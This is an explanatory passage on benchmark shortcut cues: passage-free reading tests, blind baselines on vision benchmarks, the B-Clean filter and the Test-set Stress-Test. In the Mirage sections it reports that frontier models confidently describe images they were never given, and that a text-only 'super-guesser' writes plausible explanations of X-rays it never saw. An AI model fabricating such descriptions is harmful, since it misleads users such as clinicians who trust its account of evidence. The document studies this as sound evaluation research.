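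They tested five models, all small or now outdated. With an ordinary step-by-step reasoning prompt, the models used a shortcut in fewer than 40% of responses to four-digit problems that had a strong one. A prompt that encouraged number sense raised accuracy on problems with shortcuts by up to 15% but lowered accuracy on control items by up to 12%, because the models estimated when they should have calculated. Current models probably do better, but any benchmark that rewards a shortcut still needs control items like these, because a model that uses the shortcut everywhere also lacks number sense.

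### Reading questions that students can answer without the passage

Reading researchers argued for much of the 1990s about a cue that is harder to classify. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, ran two experiments with a total of 197 college students. Students who saw the questions but not the passages scored well above chance. Those who did best tended to have high SAT verbal scores, and questions that were hard without the passage also tended to be hard with it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task substantially measured factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

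*"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) found that students could answer many questions without the passages on a test that psychologists use when diagnosing reading disorders in adults. Each of the test's two forms has 38 questions with five options, so random guessing gives about 8 correct answers. Without the passages, 115 undergraduates averaged 16 to 17. Those who scored above 120 on the verbal comprehension part of an IQ test got 18 or 19 right, and those who scored 100 or below got 13 or 14. Questions that can be answered without reading therefore help some people more than others, and a well-informed student with a reading disorder might score high enough to go undiagnosed.

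This doesn't make the test worthless. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe looked at similar results on the same test, where students without the passages got 44% to 47% right, and concluded that it clearly measures more than general knowledge. After all, those students got more than half of the questions wrong.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave students at eight secondary schools questions for a revised SAT without the passages, then asked which strategies they had used. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the 350 students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had the passages. The gap was as large as 21 percentage points on some questions. It probably understates how much the passages help, because Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students.

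The students most often said they chose answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the passage's main theme from all the questions and answers in the set. These strategies were also the most successful, and Powers and Wilson considered them more relevant than the other strategies to what the test was meant to measure.

*Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (Freedle and Kostin, 1996) supports this account. It found that students guess better when they can see more questions about the missing passage. With more questions visible, scores on a question without the passage also correlated more strongly with scores on the same question with the passage. Freedle and Kostin explain this by proposing that people look for a coherent theme with or without the passage, and they concluded that the test is probably valid. Katz and colleagues had treated a similar correlation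 as evidence against the test.

More data of this kind probably wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the two sides seem to have had different constructs in mind. Working out a passage's theme from the questions avoids the task if the test is meant to measure understanding of that particular passage, but it is an example of the ability being tested if the test is meant to measure how well someone makes sense of connected text.

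### Four questions about a suspected cue

A designer who suspects a cue can ask:

1. Does the cue hold in the population that the score should generalize to?
2. Would a competent reader use it?
3. Does it replace the input under test, such as the image, the passage or the premise?
4. Does a model that uses the cue abandon it when there is evidence against it?

A cue that doesn't hold in the population is an artifact, and the designer should remove or rebalance it unless using it is part of the skill, as with option elimination. If a cue lets a test-taker answer without using the input, the item can't measure the construct, even if the cue is true. If a cue holds but no competent reader would use it, whether to allow it depends on the benchmark's purpose. The designer should exclude it from a benchmark of human-like reading, but might want models to use a reliable pattern in scans that doctors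 can't see in a benchmark of medical diagnosis.

A cue can stay in the test if it holds in the real world, competent readers use it, and it doesn't replace reading the input. The designer then needs items where the cue points to the wrong answer, because a model that relies on a usually correct cue can miss exceptions.

Li and colleagues tested for this. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away should walk or drive there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, but here the car has to be there too.

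A model that says "drive" may have noticed this, or it may just prefer the cautious option. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. One version of each pair has a hidden constraint, such as a couch that is too heavy to carry, and the other removes it with a small edit, such as changing the couch to a lamp. If p_A is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the constraint is gone, the model's selectivity is

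S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every constrained scenario right, but its selectivity is 0. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of trials with the constraint and 31% without it, so its selectivity was 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time the constraint applied, but still chose the cautious option in 18% of trials without it. Human raters had a selectivity of 0.87, which is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

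The answer "2" in VSI-Bench is an easy case for the four questions. It would probably be much less common in another set of rooms, and a competent viewer would count the chairs. The cue replaces the video, and a model that relied on it would still say "2" if the video clearly showed five chairs. The designer should rebalance the answers.

It is disputed whether test-takers should be allowed to work out a passage's theme from the other questions. People rarely read with a list of questions beside the text unless they are taking an exam, so the cue probably doesn't hold in most populations of interest. But competent readers do use it. The cue is enough to answer some questions without the passage, though students who have the passage presumably use both. To find out whether they abandon the cue, we would need question sets in which the other questions suggest the wrong theme.

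A designer who wants to measure comprehension of the passage should exclude this cue, but one who wants to measure verbal reasoning could reasonably keep it. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) call validity "inherently stakeholder-dependent" for a similar reason, since coding ability may mean Python syntax to one user and running tasks concurrently in Go to another. A designer can exclude the cue from reading questions fairly easily by showing the model one question at a time. Freedle and Kostin's results suggest that this would remove much of the help that one question provides in answering another.

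## Testing models with part of the input removed

In a partial-input test, a designer removes the input under test and counts how many questions a model still gets right, to find out whether a cue can replace that input. For example, researchers trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI in 2018. The usual version for a visual benchmark gives a model the questions without the images, and the model's accuracy is called its blind score.

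### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the standard procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training items, and scores it on the reduced test items.

The test should remove whatever the items are supposed to require, which depends on the construct. It helps to remove several parts in turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* with multiple-choice questions about medical images. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. On average, the image therefore added less than 9 points and the question text about 24.

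The way a researcher removes an image can affect the result. The researcher can leave it out, or replace it with a white square, random noise or another patient's scan, as *PSF-Med* (2026) does. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of these questions. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat, Qwen3-VL-32B never answered "Yes". Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of these questions without an image, which is sensible but leaves the designer with no estimate of how well the model could have guessed.

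Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, object that removing an input altogether changes the task, so a model may do worse partly because the input is unfamiliar. This is a better reason to distrust a low partial-input score than a high one, because a model that beats guessing despite the unfamiliar input must still have some source of information about the answers.

The designer also has to choose between prompting an existing model and training a new one. Prompting is quick and needs no training data, but it mostly finds cues that the model has already learned. Training also finds patterns peculiar to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained a model to guess the answer from the options and some information about them, such as which dataset they came from. It scored 57.8% on one of their six datasets, where random guessing would score 20%. The prompted models averaged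 29.7% with only the options. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that average covers all six datasets, but a designer who only prompts models could clearly miss a lot of these patterns.

### Baselines and uncertainty

A partial-input score means little without a baseline. Chance accuracy is the average of 1/K over all items, where K is the number of options an item has. The majority-class baseline matters when some answers are more common than others. In one part of Lotfinia and colleagues' data, a medical language model that saw only the question text scored 91.8%, but always answering "Yes" would have scored 100% because every finding asked about was present. In another part, where "No" was slightly more common, the same model scored 46.4%, while always answering "No" would have scored 53.6%.

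A model can also score above chance by favoring one answer position, if that position is correct more often than the others. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four answer options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions without the questions. On a set of these items, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance. However, it chose option A on 92% of the items, and always choosing A would have scored 28.7%.

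If a benchmark mixes question types, the designer should also compute the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for each type, as Agrawal and colleagues did for their 2015 visual dataset. A partial-input model that merely matches this accuracy has probably learned only which answer is most common for each type, though that is also a cue. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, balances the answers within each question template and reports a text-only baseline for every category.

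For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A blind score of 40% has a margin of about 5.5 points on 300 questions and about 1.9 points on 2,500. Questions about the same image or patient aren't independent, so Lotfinia and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling patients rather than individual questions. On all 2,548 of their questions, the text-only model scored 55.3% (interval 53.1% to 57.5%), while always answering "No" scored 52.0% (49.6% to 54.3%). The intervals overlap, and the model left some questions unanswered, so its three-point lead is weak evidence of a cue.

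Comparisons between two predictors are better when both answer the same questions. Kang and colleagues make this comparison with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one predictor got right and the other got wrong. Repeating each question also helps identify items that have a cue. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders. A model that guesses would be right five or more times on 2.7% of items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, while guessing would produce about 0.2 such items.

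### Frontier models without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the test on GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then frontier models. The title refers to models describing images they were never given. In a separate test of 200 questions about nonexistent images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

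The main experiment used six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general image and video understanding, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medical exam questions. Asadi and colleagues removed the images or videos but changed nothing else, so the prompts still included the instruction to answer based on the image. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. Random guessing alone would produce some correct answers, so these percentages overstate how much the models could infer from the text.

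Asadi and colleagues also write that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. The counts they give for three models and three benchmarks don't quite fit this claim. The table converts those counts to percentages, and its last column shows the scores after their cleaning procedure, B-Clean.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
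|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
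| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, images also added more points than the model scored without them. The counts may come from a separate run. Even so, every score without images in the table is well above chance, which is 20% for the two medical benchmarks and 25% for MMMU-Pro.

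How much the image helps also depends heavily on the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains, and models' accuracy gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across them.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained a model to do well without images by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On ReXVQA's test questions, this "super-guesser" did better than all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that described X-rays it had never seen.

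The radiologists' scores come from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Three radiology residents, who are doctors still in training, scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases. They also hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model knows more radiology than they do. It does show that a model can beat them on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray. The paper describes a multimodal model's higher score as a milestone for AI, but its results tables include no text-only baseline.

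### Telling the model to guess

Researchers often run blind tests by telling the model that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silently leaving the image out, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on all three when the prompt said that the image was gone and that the model should "take your best guess based on your knowledge". The model did better with silent omission in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, better with the instruction to guess in 5, and equally well in 2.

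They infer that when a model assumes it has an image, it uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it guesses openly. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) offer a related hypothesis in *Mirage Probes*, based on the internal activations of two open models. They suggest that some blind answers come directly from associations in the text, and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. They argue that removing cues from the text wouldn't fix the second kind.

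A model without an image has only the prompt and its memory, so an imagined image can't add new information about the correct answer. If imagining one raises accuracy above the baseline, the question must contain a cue, or the model must have memorized something about the benchmark. Memorization is possible here, since Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy rose on two benchmarks when the prompt named the dataset. The gap between the two prompts may also have a simpler explanation, such as the model answering more cautiously when told the image is missing. The experiment covered only one model, so it doesn't show how general the gap is.

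A designer should run both versions and report the higher score, along with how often the model declined to answer. Only removing the image without comment would be useless for a model like Gemma-4-26B, which declines to answer without one. Only using the instruction to guess would have underestimated GPT-5.1's performance.

### What B-Clean removes

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' proposed remedy. It works as follows:

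1. Run every model in the comparison on the full benchmark without images.
2. Remove every question that at least one of them answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and also remove the test questions that it gets right.
4. Score all the models, with images, on what remains.

They skipped the optional step and compared GPT-5.1 with the two Gemini models. This left only 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000, and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730.

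Much of this loss could be due to luck. If three models guess independently and at random on five-option questions, at least one will be right on about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them. B-Clean would then remove about half of a benchmark that had no cues. Real models often make the same guess, so B-Clean probably removed fewer questions by luck than this, but the share removed is still a poor measure of how many questions had a cue.

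The procedure also biases the set of questions that remain. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the images, so any hunch the models get from the text now tends to mislead them. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA even with the images, below the chance level of 20%. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

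Those comparisons are fairly noisy. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, but they were only 2.0 and 1.1 points apart on the cleaned versions, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The evidence is firmer that GPT-5.1's 8-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro disappeared on the cleaned version.

### How much could be knowledge of disease frequency?

Some of the accuracy that models reach on medical benchmarks without seeing the image could come from real medical knowledge. Many questions describe a patient's age and symptoms, and a doctor who couldn't see the scan would also guess a diagnosis that is common in such patients. Asadi and colleagues suggest that medical benchmarks are easier to answer without the image partly because medicine depends so much on statistics. Wang and colleagues judge such clues separately for each question, since a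 patient's age or sex may be clinically necessary in one and give the answer away in another.

One result in *Mirage* seems to count against this explanation. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose a nonexistent picture of a mole, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. The model named a disease much more often than it reported a normal result, and melanoma and heart attacks came up often. Most moles are harmless, so these answers don't match how common the conditions are. But the prompt asked for a diagnosis, which encourages the model to name a disease. Exam questions are also mostly about sick patients, so a bias towards disease may help on a benchmark even if it would be wrong in a clinic.

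The super-guesser is harder to interpret. ReXVQA's questions come from the reports of real patients in four US health systems, so the model could learn how often each finding occurs. But GPT-4o wrote the questions and answer options from those reports, so the model could also learn how GPT-4o phrases wrong options. The study has no condition that separates the two, such as a predictor that uses only published disease frequencies or a test on questions somebody else wrote about similar patients.

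Balancing the answers keeps a model from gaining accuracy because one answer is more common. The text-only model got 46.4% on a part of Lotfinia and colleagues' data that has, for each of 13 findings, 50 X-rays with the finding and 50 without it, so the name of the finding doesn't help predict the answer. Balanced data is a better test of reading X-rays, but it doesn't show whether real disease frequency or the choice of cases helped on unbalanced data.

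If a benchmark is meant to measure vision, the blind score is a problem whether it comes from real-world frequencies or from patterns GPT-4o introduced. The source matters more for predicting how the model will do in a hospital, where only the real-world frequencies still hold.

### A low score doesn't clear a dataset

A partial-input score near chance does not prove that a dataset is sound, though researchers have often treated it as proof. Feng and colleagues built two altered versions of SNLI to show why it isn't.

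The simpler dataset contains three copies of every item, each with a different label and with the name of that label in place of the premise. A hypothesis-only model is given the same hypothesis with three different labels, so it can't do better than chance. A model that is given both parts can get every item right by using the label name in the premise.

A premise-only test would catch that immediately. So in the other version, Feng and colleagues hid the label in a pair of code words, with one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

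| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither half of the item alone helps predict the label. The two code words together determine it, so a model can score 100% by learning nine combinations, without understanding the sentences.

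Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, which means the classifier solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The correct label is contradiction, because the boy in the premise is smiling at the camera.

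Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to people. The label may be too strong in this example, since people do tend to smile at cameras, but neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only test would have revealed the cue.

Cues like this may be common in visual data. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched a later version of the 2015 visual dataset for simple rules that predict answers. About 90% of the roughly 1.1 million rules it found combined words in the question with objects in the image. One rule predicts "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket.

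Newer evidence on large models supports the warning, though for a different reason. Ovcharov removed the exam items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6, which wasn't used to select the items, scored 51.5%. So a low score may only mean that the tested model was too weak to find the cue. This doesn't test Feng and colleagues' point about cues spread across both parts of the input, for which there is less evidence on current large models.

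### A high score doesn't show that models ignore the rest

A high partial-input score does not show that models given the full input rely on the same cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether they do by editing the part of the input that the partial-input model is not given.

Two researchers tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI. It labeled 70% of items correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91% when it also had the premise. The researchers then picked test items that looked likely to contain artifacts because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered them correctly. For 300 of these items, one researcher rewrote the premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis the same. The other checked the new labels without seeing the intended labels.

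For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the premise now entails the hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still give its original answer, which would now be wrong.

| Change of correct label | Accuracy after the edit |
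|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 78% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment to neutral | 76% |
| Entailment to contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral to entailment | 42% |

The model that saw both parts got 73% right on average. The word-counting model got only 16%, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new giveaway words. On another 300 items from a related task, where a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa got 75% to 76%.

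Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models can learn to use the whole input even when they train on data full of artifacts. They call a high partial-input score a warning sign rather than proof of a problem. The 42% suggests that the artifacts still had some influence. SNLI's workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail, and RoBERTa may have kept predicting neutral because of such details even after the new premise confirmed them. These edits may instead have been harder to judge.

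Large models seem to differ in this respect. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) found that many of twelve language models could beat chance on the original questions from the options alone, but that the models' ranking stayed nearly the same on questions where the options alone were no help. This supports the 2022 result, at least for the ranking.

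Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether five multimodal models use the image by swapping one patient's X-ray for another's while keeping the question the same. Three of the models changed 48% to 54% of their previously correct answers when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, but only 22% to 26% when it was the same. These three models use the image, though not reliably. Of the other two, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" whatever the X-ray showed, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both cases.

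A partial-input score above the right baseline therefore shows that the remaining input contains a cue, but not where the cue came from or whether a model uses it when given the full input. Lotfinia and colleagues could explain the text-only model's 91.8% because they knew that every finding in that part of the data was present. They learned which models used the X-rays only by swapping the images.

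## Separating prior knowledge from patterns in the benchmark

A model that answers a visual question without the image may be using knowledge about the world or a pattern it learned from the benchmark. To tell these apart, a designer can score a text-only model before and after training it on other questions from the same benchmark. Knowledge from pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text, should help from the start, while patterns peculiar to the benchmark should help only after the extra training.

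Brown and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test, first posted in November 2025. It comes closer to separating the two sources than an ordinary blind test does, but both scores can be misleading.

### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

A model's zero-shot score is its score without any training on examples from the benchmark. The procedure compares it with a score after such training:

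1. Score a language model zero-shot on the text of the questions and answer options, without images or videos.
2. Split the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the text and correct answers of four folds.
4. Score that copy on the fifth fold, again without images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every fold has had a turn as the fifth.
6. Average the scores from step 4 and subtract the zero-shot score.

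Each question gets its score from a copy of the model that wasn't trained on that question. The copy can't have memorized the answer from the training folds, but it may have learned from them that "2" is a common answer.

The score of a single question x is its bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a score with partial credit for close answers. If s_ZS(x) is the zero-shot score on the same question, the gain is

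Δs(x) = s(x) − s_ZS(x),

and the benchmark's gain is the average over all questions.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 before training on the other questions and 0.70 after. The gain of 0.45 suggests that those questions contain a useful pattern. If the probability is 0.70 both times, the question is just as easy to answer blind, but the model didn't need the benchmark to learn how. Designers should therefore rank questions by s(x) to find every one that a model can answer blind, and by Δs(x) to find what the model learns from the benchmark itself.

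Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model from 2024. The full procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, so computing time is little reason to skip it.

### Results on five benchmarks

Like VSI-Bench, CV-Bench uses questions built from templates. Its questions are about counts, positions and distances in images. MMMU has college-level questions from 30 subjects. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions selected from older benchmarks because answering them seemed to require the image. Brown and colleagues included MMStar as a control.

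| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2-7B, after training on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The GPT-4o column shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, while the Qwen columns show averages of probabilities and partial credit, so the GPT-4o scores aren't directly comparable with the Qwen scores.

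VSI-Bench and MMMU gave nearly opposite results. On VSI-Bench, the small model started near chance on the multiple-choice questions and improved a lot after training on the other folds. On MMMU, the training produced no measurable improvement, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% right without images or any such training. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU mostly reflects pretrained knowledge. They also compared three sizes of the multimodal model LLaVA-OneVision. Its blind score rose with the size of its language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. This makes sense because larger language models contain more college-level knowledge, which doesn't help with questions such as how many chairs are in a particular room.

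The gain from training can reveal a difference between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses. Zero-shot, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would have looked about equally safe on a blind test alone. After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

*Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar contrast using separate training data. Training InternVL3-8B on a large set of spatial questions with the visual input removed raised its VSI-Bench score from 42.1 to 50.2. The same training raised its score on MMSI-Bench, another spatial benchmark, only from 28.0 to 28.2, so spatial questions evidently don't have to be as predictable as those in VSI-Bench.

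Some of the patterns show up in simple counts. Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the correct answer to over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions. They also looked at CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer. A book was the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included one, and a bookcase in none of 42. Part of this pattern probably holds in most photographs of rooms, because bookcases tend to stand against the far wall.

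### Predictors simple enough to inspect

Fine-tuning a language model can show that a benchmark has a pattern without showing what the pattern is. So Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features they chose by hand. The forest trains in seconds, and a designer can see how much each feature contributed.

VSI-Bench's size questions ask for an object's longest dimension in centimeters. The forest scored 61.4% on them, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on answer frequencies. It relied almost entirely on one feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds, which had an importance of 0.968 out of 1. That average is a good guess for dishwashers, which had a mean of 90.4 cm and a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, but a poor one for ceiling lights, where the figures were 71.8 cm and 55.8 cm.

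Hand-made features can accidentally include the answer. For instance, computing "how often this question's correct answer was correct in the other folds" requires knowing the correct answer. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold. If any feature's value changes, that feature depends on the answer and must be removed.

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained similar predictors on 19 multiple-choice language benchmarks. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. They used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, on the words and word pairs in the prompts or on measures such as readability. A classifier like this can't reason about law or space, so its success means that some items don't require such reasoning.

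Because the benchmarks had different numbers of options, they measured success with Cohen's κ:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the classifier's accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally common answers, a κ of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a κ of 0.6 means 80%. The best classifier exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on a few, including one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference.

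Pacchiardi and colleagues then looked at 44 language models, all now outdated. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifier predicted correctly, though the evidence was only moderate. The researchers acknowledge that those items may simply be easier.

A logistic regression has no prior knowledge before training, so it has no zero-shot score to subtract. It learns every pattern from the benchmark, but some of those patterns may still be real-world regularities, like the link between "amazing" and positive reviews.

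*Judging by the Cover* (2026) raises the same problem for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. A classifier that uses only surface features, such as length, hedging and negation, reaches an AUC of about 0.71, so it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its success may come from the subject matter, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial.

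A designer who knows how a cue arose can make it uninformative and measure how much performance drops. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) did this for benchmarks that ask whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Its classifier used 27 features that do not depend on which words appear. Four of them measure formatting, such as the rates of line breaks and curly quotes. Making those four uninformative lowered the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.20 to 0.27. The study treats artifacts of the data pipeline as spurious but counts differences in writing style as legitimate evidence.

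### Other reasons for a large gain

The model may have learned the answer format rather than which option to choose. On CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's zero-shot answers began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the same credit as a random guess. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points. The gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns, so the CV-Bench figure is less precise than it looks.

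Format can matter even more than this. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, the text-only model Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4% on MMMU zero-shot and 42.4% with two solved examples in its prompt. Two examples can't have taught it much about the patterns in MMMU. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar in mathematics. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model beat the original by 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished once all the models had been trained on the benchmark's questions, with only one correct answer supplied. A designer could reduce this problem by adding a few solved examples to the zero-shot prompt, in the same format but from a different benchmark.

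Random folds can also inflate the gain, because questions about the same scene share information. If one question gives the order in which a lamp, a sofa and a sink appear in a video, that order helps answer another question about the same video. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all the questions about a scene in the same fold. On VSI-Bench, grouping lowered the random forest's score from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because it did worse on questions about order of appearance. The language model's gain only fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so shared scenes account for little of that gain.

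This can also happen with questions by the same writer. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) split OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, so that the test items came from people who had written none of the training items. Accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. If a few people wrote most of a benchmark, it makes sense to group the folds by writer too.

A gain that survives these checks may still reflect a real-world regularity. Dishwashers, for example, are about 90 cm tall because manufacturers build them to fit under kitchen counters. Qwen2-7B may have encoded this fact only imprecisely, or may not have used it until it was trained on the benchmark. The Test-set Stress-Test can't distinguish a true fact from an accident of the dataset, because learning either one improves the score on the held-out fold. A designer would have to check the pattern against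 outside data, such as a shop's catalogue for dishwasher sizes or another collection of rooms for chair counts.

Another check is whether the learned pattern helps on a different benchmark. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a video model on questions about which action a short clip showed, after removing every question the model could reliably answer without the clip. Its text-only accuracy on held-out questions still rose from 19.3% to 49.8%. On Perception Test, where the videos and answer options come from elsewhere, text-only accuracy rose from 21.3% to 38.3%, but accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%.

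Shin and colleagues argue that the original model's prior reflects which actions usually go with which objects, while fine-tuning added a pattern from the training set. The lack of improvement with the video supports this. But a pattern found only in the training set shouldn't have raised text-only accuracy on Perception Test. Some of that rise may come from the filter. Like B-Clean, it makes the starting score artificially low, so almost any change to the model would raise it.

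### Leaked test items

A high zero-shot score with a small gain from training on the other folds can come from general knowledge or from memorization of the test. A model that had memorized the test would already answer correctly without the image, so it would have little left to learn.

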